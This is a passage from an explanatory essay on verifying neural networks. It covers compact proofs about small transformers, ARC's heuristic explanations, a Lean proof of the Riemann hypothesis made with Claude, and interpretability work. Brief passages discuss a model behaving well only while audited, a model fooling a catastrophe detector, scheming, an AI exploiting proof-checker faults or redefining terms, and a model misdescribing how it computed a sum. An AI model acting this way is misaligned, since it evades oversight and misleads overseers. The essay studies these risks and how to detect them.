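| ReLU(x) | ReLU(2 − x) | Possible x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | from 0 to 2 | x + 2 − x = 2 |
| on | off | 2 or more | x, so at least 2 |
| off | on | 0 or less | 2 − x, so at least 2 |
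| off | off | none | no output to check |

The cases form a tree, and each leaf contains only linear inequalities. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the verifier attaches a list of numbers to each leaf. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds the results to get a contradiction such as 2 < 2. None of this arithmetic needs to mean anything to a person.

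With N ReLUs there can be $2^N$ leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proofs of Marabou, a leading verifier, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons for this reason. A verifier can often skip most of the splits. If the toy network's specification covered only inputs between 0 and 1, for example, both ReLUs would always be on, and one case would be enough. But probably no proof method can always avoid long proofs. If every true claim of this kind had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

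So each trace is short, but in the worst case a proof about every input may take as much work as checking exponentially many traces. A particular trained network may have regularities that allow a much shorter proof.

### Shorter proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much such regularities help. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. This task has an exact specification and only $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

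Gross and colleagues worked out how one of the models picks the largest number and confirmed that the others work the same way. Each model has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output according to those weights, so the model nearly always outputs the largest. The output hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without going through the head.

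In each theorem, Gross and colleagues proved that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. The proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this design, never outputs a number higher than that model's accuracy. The other is a trace of the program running on the weights of the particular model. A person can read the argument, and without it the trace would not be evidence about accuracy. Because the trace is much longer than the argument, they measured proof length by the number of operations the program needs.

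They wrote 102 such programs. The table shows four of them, with averages over all 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

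The unexplained dimensions are the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. A brute-force proof uses no structure, so each of the 64 outputs on each of the $2^{24}$ inputs counts as a separate dimension.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The cubic proof runs it only on inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is right on all the simpler inputs built from a given input in this way, it is right on that input too. For 5, 9, 41, 12, the simpler inputs include 5, 5, 41, 12 and 9, 9, 41, 12. The work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fifth power. The proof is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

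To shorten the proof further, the program has to examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y to a total and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the worst cases are 0 for the first part and −10 for the second, so examining them separately guarantees only that the total is at least −10. The mean+diff trick moves whatever depends only on y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which gives 0 again. In the sub-cubic proofs, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy while keeping the proofs about the same length.

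Gross and colleagues could not always repair the loss. The model computes how much weight to give each number by, in effect, multiplying several matrices together. The product is very close to a single simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next one, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the small errors combining in the most harmful way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The same thing happens when we add 100 errors that are each +1 or −1. If they are random, the total is usually around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for 100. These models had one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in deeper networks there is often no short,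 readable reason why errors fail to build up.

Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs require and provide understanding. The shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, and the team couldn't handle the model's copying without a lot of computation because they didn't fully understand how it worked. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for models whose attention was closer to the single simple pattern. There is less evidence that proofs provide understanding. When one short proof replaced each row of the direct path's matrix with the average row, its guarantee got only slightly worse, which shows that this path hardly depends on the last number. But Gross and colleagues concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

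The experiment also can't show that a short proof needs a human who understands it. The researchers studied the model first and then wrote programs using what they had learned, so the results show that understanding can shorten a proof. A machine might have found the same shortcuts without describing them to anyone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the more modest claim that compact proofs can be used to grade explanations from any source, by turning each explanation into a verification program and measuring how good a guarantee the program gives and how much computation it needs.

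The proof with the strongest guarantee used no understanding, which supports the view that steps don't need a human meaning. But it was feasible only because there were just 16.8 million inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 5,000-token contracts has 22,526 digits. A proof about all of them would have to use the evaluator's structure, which someone or something would first have to find.

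### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and that it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure.

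ARC therefore wants what it calls heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate, without proof, that a tenth of them are 0. Anyone who finds further structure can overturn the estimate. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

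If an explanation needn't be a proof, we need another way to tell good ones from bad ones. ARC proposes surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so correctly guessing a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. An explanation adds bits of surprise whenever it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise.

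ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The bits feed a block of seven AND and OR gates, with some NOTs. The same bits also feed a second block of seven gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on all 256 inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
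| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| the NOTs in the two blocks also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| each AND in one block also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 "true" outputs is like a coin toss, which gives 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four input combinations, so pointing it out leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. One block computes the opposite of the other, so the circuit's output is "P or not P", which is always true. Pointing this out amounts to a proof, but mentioning only the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise without being one.

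In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects that the explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A person doesn't need to follow the explanation, because an algorithm uses it to estimate a quantity people care about, such as how often a model's output would set off a "catastrophe detector", a second system that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not.

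Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that they are independent, the probability that the detector goes off is $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. The approach is also relevant to a system that behaves well only while people audit it, because ARC doesn't allow its algorithms to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. A good record is therefore weak evidence unless something in the weights explains it.

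### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm for plain networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the variances and some finer statistics, without ever running an input through the network.

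For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling with that much compute would usually find no such event.

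However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from 2026, offers trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. One of them has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. By checking each of its linear regions, ARC predicted its error rate of about 1 in 13,000, with a total surprise of around 40 bits. As with the sawtooth, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so this method soon becomes impractical. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. It would consider matching random sampling on most of the larger networks a major breakthrough, although language models can easily do the tasks these networks perform.

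Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code except what the program outputs. Studying the weights of a network scrambled this way would reveal nothing beyond its outputs. ARC hopes to get around this by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC says that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that the search must reliably explain any scheming by the model, even scheming that doesn't affect its performance in training, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

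Christiano accepts that this may not work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that networks have good explanations, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them isn't much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### No specification for good advice

Even if ARC succeeds, or proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to write the specification. This can be done for finding the largest of four numbers, but there is no mathematical definition of a good score for a contract. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats or translates English into Hindi correctly, because nobody can define these tasks mathematically. That is why people use deep learning for them. The lawyer's firm presumably trained an evaluator because it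 could not write down what makes a contract risky.

Albarghouthi responds by specifying narrower properties. A network should be robust, meaning that tiny changes to the input don't change the output. It should be safe, meaning that it never enters certain bad states. It should also be consistent, meaning that if it places A on top of B and B on top of C, it doesn't place C on top of A. For the contract evaluator, one might require that correcting a typo never moves the score by more than a point, and that removing a cap on liability never lowers it. Both guarantees are worthwhile, but an evaluator that gives every contract a score of 50 would satisfy them.

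Even narrow properties can be hard to state when the input is text. The position of another aircraft is a few numbers, so "approaching from the left" can be written as an inequality, but "unlimited liability" has no such definition. A firm could prove that no contract containing those two words scores below 20, and the evaluator could still give a 5 to a contract that states "the supplier's liability shall not be capped". To cover every wording, the specification would need a program that recognises unlimited liability, which would probably be another neural network. The theorem would then relate the outputs of two networks, which is useful if the lawyer has better reasons to trust the recogniser than the evaluator, for example because people can check its verdicts more easily than a risk score.

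ARC's catastrophe detector has the same weakness. One could build it from existing AI models that investigate each output, but ARC acknowledges that a smarter model might learn to fool it. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to, and observes that no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well. The essay favours systems that leave hard questions to the user's later judgment. But a specification for such a system would have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved.

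Another reply is to look for departures from normal behaviour without defining "good", which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. This would mean explaining why the evaluator does well on audited cases, then flagging any new case in which a good-looking output has a different cause. If the audited drafts' scores depended on their clauses, but a new draft scored as safe because of the supplier's name, the lawyer would get a warning even though nobody had defined risk.

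This needs a precise definition of "for the same reason", but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, no one has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models do well at all. The detector would also react only to differences from the audited drafts. It might flag a correct score because a new statute had made an unfamiliar clause important. And if the evaluator had favoured one supplier in all the audited drafts without the auditors noticing, the detector would treat the favouritism as normal.

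## A proof checked by machines before anyone had read it

Mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove, so proofs are a good test of whether steps still need a meaning humans can understand once the claim is precise. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code and no paper. A day later a group of experts declared the proof correct, though reading all of it by then would have required a pace of nearly 200 lines per second.

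The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

when the real part of s is greater than 1. There is a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that its other zeros all have real part ½. As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains, knowing where the zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

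Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic.

The code fills 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. Each declaration is a named definition or theorem, so the proof is like a trace in which every line is a labelled result and a program checks each line against earlier ones. Mathlib, the library Lean users have built since 2017, has only 2.5 million lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

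Alpöge first said he had left out a paper because it would have run to more than 250,000 pages. He later called this figure a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000.

### Four checks and one line to read

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof after working through four questions from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. Buzzard had posted the questions on the Xena blog eight days before the release, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

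| Question | How the communities answered it | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | They used Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | people |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof | computers |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib | computers |
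| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | computers |

The third check matters because an AI could redefine a term somewhere in those millions of lines and make the theorem trivial. The fourth guards against faults in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI try this unprompted, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement if set theory is consistent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran con-leche on the whole proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

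Only the first question needed human judgment. Buzzard shows why with Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version that covers all of them is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no n meets both conditions.

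Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of ζ has real part ½, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the point s = 1. It uses the zeta function that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) built for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the formal statement Loeffler first announced lacked the condition that s is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Loeffler and Stoll's construction gives about −0.977 there. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, but a proof checker would not have flagged its absence.

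The release also contains the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a related family of functions. Its five theorems take nineteen lines to state, which a competent number theorist can read in an afternoon. By contrast, a reader of the company Axiom's recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the hard ones. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

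### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers started by deleting code that the main theorems didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that an automated attempt could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026) records in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that a larger effort had cut the total by about a fifth by 26 November.

The day before, however, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, had released a complete rewrite in two editions. The readable edition has documentation and a guide for human readers. The compact edition has as few lines as its makers could manage. The published figures count different things:

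| Version | Lines of code | All lines, including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | about 17.5 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 478,000 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

Sernau put the original at 15 million lines, presumably leaving out blank ones. By that count, the compact edition is about 200 times shorter and the readable edition about 50 times shorter. If every line is counted, the factors are about 155 and 37.

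Jay reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. A paper would have cited most of these in a line each. But that 6.6% is still around a million lines, more than ten times the length of the whole compact edition, so Sernau's team must also have shortened the argument itself.

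The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The rewrite takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, provided that Mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein's team ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

The theorems in the two releases are worded identically but rest on different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the versions and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower ones were not. He had not formally checked that they are equivalent. Nobody suggests that the difference matters, but a successful kernel run can't rule it out, because the kernel doesn't check what the statement means.

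### How much anyone can explain

According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as using most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

Rubinstein produced a working guide with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and aims for the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality, which is the hard part, to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. It proves none of these outright, though it works through the simplest case in full. So within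 two days a number theorist could follow the last stage of the argument and see what it depended on, but could not yet learn from the guide why the main inequality holds.

The guide predates the rewrite, and the readable edition should make the next version easier to write. Progress on the code then slowed. On 27 November, Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found that volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition. It was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of declarations the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks the effort is stuck until someone has a larger idea. Dehaye isn't a neutral judge, because he had hoped to find a much shorter version himself, but his complaint that the new proof is "still not the proof I would find elegant" has nothing to do with its validity.

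He also points to a positive number that the condensed proof uses but never computes, and to a dispute about which convention the community should adopt at that point. A proof can be valid without the number, but someone who wants to know why the theorem is true might well want it.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Aaronson, who had expected the proof to hold up, thought that distilling its ideas would take years, so the lack of a full readable account after two weeks is weak evidence that none is possible.

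The compact edition is better evidence about what shortening can do. At a minute per line of code and 40 hours a week, a reader would need about 120 years for the original and about 32 weeks for the compact edition, which is not unusual for a hard proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres is far longer than the compact edition, at about 500,000 lines according to Hales. Mathematicians had written that argument on paper before anyone formalised it. If length had been the main obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof, the rewrite should have removed most of that obstacle.

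Yet the edition for human readers is four times as long as the compact one. A reader needs to know which of a thousand lemmas contains the main idea and which are routine, while a kernel can check the proof without this information. Gross and colleagues concluded from studying small transformers that short proofs require and provide understanding. Making this proof 200 times shorter presumably required some understanding, though perhaps more from Claude than from any person. So far, the shorter proof has mainly provided a faster check and a better place to start reading.

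### Whether the check settles the matter

For some mathematicians, the essential work was done on 21 November. Six weeks earlier, Hales wrote that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a checked proof is about as good as a proof can be. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and anyone can now use those consequences without understanding why the hypothesis holds.

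A second event on 20 November supports this side of the argument. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. A proof that people can read may still contain errors that an expert misses after months of reading.

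De Toffoli and Duede take the other side in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it, because only then does it give them reasons other than testimony to believe the theorem. In principle, a mathematician can check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else. They admit that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians rely on one another outside their own fields.

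De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony seems weaker than they suggest. Anyone with a good desktop computer can rerun the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. They still have to trust the checking software and the machine, but someone reading a 900-page proof has to trust their own memory and attention over months. De Toffoli and Duede's point about what else a proof should supply is stronger. In an interview that Williams quotes, Tao explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. They can't learn what the new connection is just from knowing that a kernel accepts the proof. Both sides can therefore agree that the theorem is true and that mathematicians don't yet understand why, and much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "proof".

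The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had raised the issue in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to more than a thousand particular arrangements of regions and used a computer to check each one. Tymoczko held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from start to finish. Nobody had done this with the computer's part. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a kind of experiment, and had changed what they meant by a proof. Paul Teller replied a year later that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof.

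The checks have since become much stronger. *Programs and Proofs* (Wang, 2026) notes that researchers formally verified the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant now called Rocq. Belief in the Riemann proof still rests on running programs, as Tymoczko would have pointed out, but many people have repeated the experiment with checkers that different teams wrote in different programming languages.

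In another respect the Riemann proof is a more extreme case than Tymoczko's. Appel and Haken wrote the outline themselves and could explain why the computer's cases were enough, so the machine filled in a lemma whose purpose everyone understood. Alpöge's release left readers to recover even the outline from the code. Tymoczko's word "surveyable" covers both checking a proof and understanding it, but a patient reader could confirm every line of the compact edition in under a year and might still be unable to tell a colleague how the proof works.

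### A readable proof next to a checked one

Even if Alpöge had published a paper alongside the code, checking the code would not have shown that the paper was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how a written proof and its Lean version can differ when an AI does the translation.

The simplest example from Bastounis and colleagues is the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. The correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, makes this obvious. They gave ChatGPT a false argument based on $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1, and asked it to translate the argument into a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, but the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate was still wrong.

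Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m+4 derivatives of another function. The nearest Lean theorem requires m+5, so it proves less. This difference may be harmless, because the functions are smooth and an extra derivative is usually available. Elsewhere, though, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs its own referees.

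This happens because an AI translating a written proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and no step checks whether the code follows the written argument. If that argument contains an error, the AI can finish only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than some other problems no computer can solve. Like the lower bounds for shallow circuits, this result is about handling all possible cases at once. A careful reader can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did.

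Torres observes that the Riemann release avoided this problem by having no paper. The problem returns as soon as somebody writes one. Lean doesn't check whether Rubinstein's guide or the comments in the readable edition describe the code correctly. Likewise, if the lawyer's provider sends a verified trace of the evaluator's run with a page of reasons in plain English, the verification covers only the trace, and she would have to judge the page herself.

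### What the lawyer lacks

A lawyer with a proof like Alpöge's wouldn't need its steps to be meaningful. She would read the nineteen lines, or ask someone she trusts to read them, and let the checkers verify the rest. This works because mathematicians agreed on what the zeta function is, and had a precise statement of what Riemann said about its zeros, more than a century and a half before they had a proof.

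She can't write the corresponding lines for her contract, because nobody has a definition of contract risk to put in the statement file. Most of the other things people train networks to judge also lack such a definition.

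## Whether human-meaningful steps can be found inside trained networks

Since nobody can write down what a correct contract score is, the lawyer needs reasons she can judge for herself. A group of lines in the evaluator's trace might be such a reason, though no single line is. If someone showed her that forty thousand of the multiplications together test whether the draft has a termination clause, she could treat them as one step and check it by reading the draft. Checking the trace this way depends on whether trained networks split into such groups and whether anyone can find them.

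Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Its clearest successes are with very small networks.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer they had trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. Each answer takes about 280,000 multiplications.

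Nanda and colleagues reduced these to three statements. Here a and b are the two numbers, and k stands for each of five frequencies that emerged in training (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52):

1. For each k, look up the cosine and sine of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the angle 2πk(a+b)/113.
3. Give each possible answer c the score $\sum_k \cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big)$, and output the answer with the highest score.

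The first step places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The second adds the two angles with the identities taught in school, such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

Going once round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network gets the remainder without a separate step. In the third step, the right answer makes every angle a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5. Because 113 is prime, a wrong answer leaves every cosine below 1.

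With k = 14 alone, the competition would be close. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 29 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies, 29 scores only 1.4 against 5. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

The formula in the third step accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did better on sums it hadn't seen when Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from the scores, but it failed when they removed the five frequencies. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can check these steps and prove that the method is right.

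The second step is the least well explained. Nanda and colleagues showed that most neurons output roughly the products the identities require, but didn't derive this from the weights. In 2024, Yip and colleagues explained this step for a closely related network by showing that its neurons together approximate an integral. The explanation also doesn't apply to every network that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that a modest change in design can produce a network that adds by a different method.

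The researchers also had the advantage that mathematicians had named the steps long before. Someone who sees five clean waves in a table of weights knows what waves can be used to compute. But a network that evaluates contracts may well group clauses in ways lawyers have no word for.

### Attribution graphs

Single neurons in large language models have mostly seemed much harder to read, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. To get around this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a more readable substitute for parts of the model.

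A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the output of the original model's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between its attention layers. The transcoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million units, called features, but training penalises it for using many at once, and an average of 235 are active per token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word in an acronym.

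Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set contained only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

A stand-in that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the transcoder's error at each layer and add it back as an error node. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The repaired model necessarily matches the original's output exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, but the method doesn't explain the values in those nodes.

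In the resulting attribution graph, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of s and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to t is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph is therefore a kind of trace, with the same sort of local check but far fewer lines, and with labels on most of them.

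One graph shows how the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for saying "DAG". A reader can judge these steps, but the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on those three words, because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

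A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes. For another acronym, they compared how much survives. The completeness score is the share of the important inputs that comes from labelled nodes rather than from errors or deleted nodes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
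| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but those nodes leave more than 40% of the important inputs unexplained. A stricter measure is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. That share was 61% in one representative graph of the 18-layer model, made with the largest transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model works the way the graphs indicate by changing the activity of individual features and measuring the effects. The observed ranking of effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking predicted from the graphs. One layer after a change, the repaired model and the original responded in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

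Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

One of the successes is an account of how a model adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the total, while others look up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of the stockings, the model gave a plausible reason that wasn't the cause. But here researchers could look inside the model and find steps that people can judge as easily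 as the ones it described.

The contract evaluator would be a harder case because its input is longer. At 235 active features per token, a 5,000-token draft would have about 1.2 million active features. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which split the activity at a single layer into features. Even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

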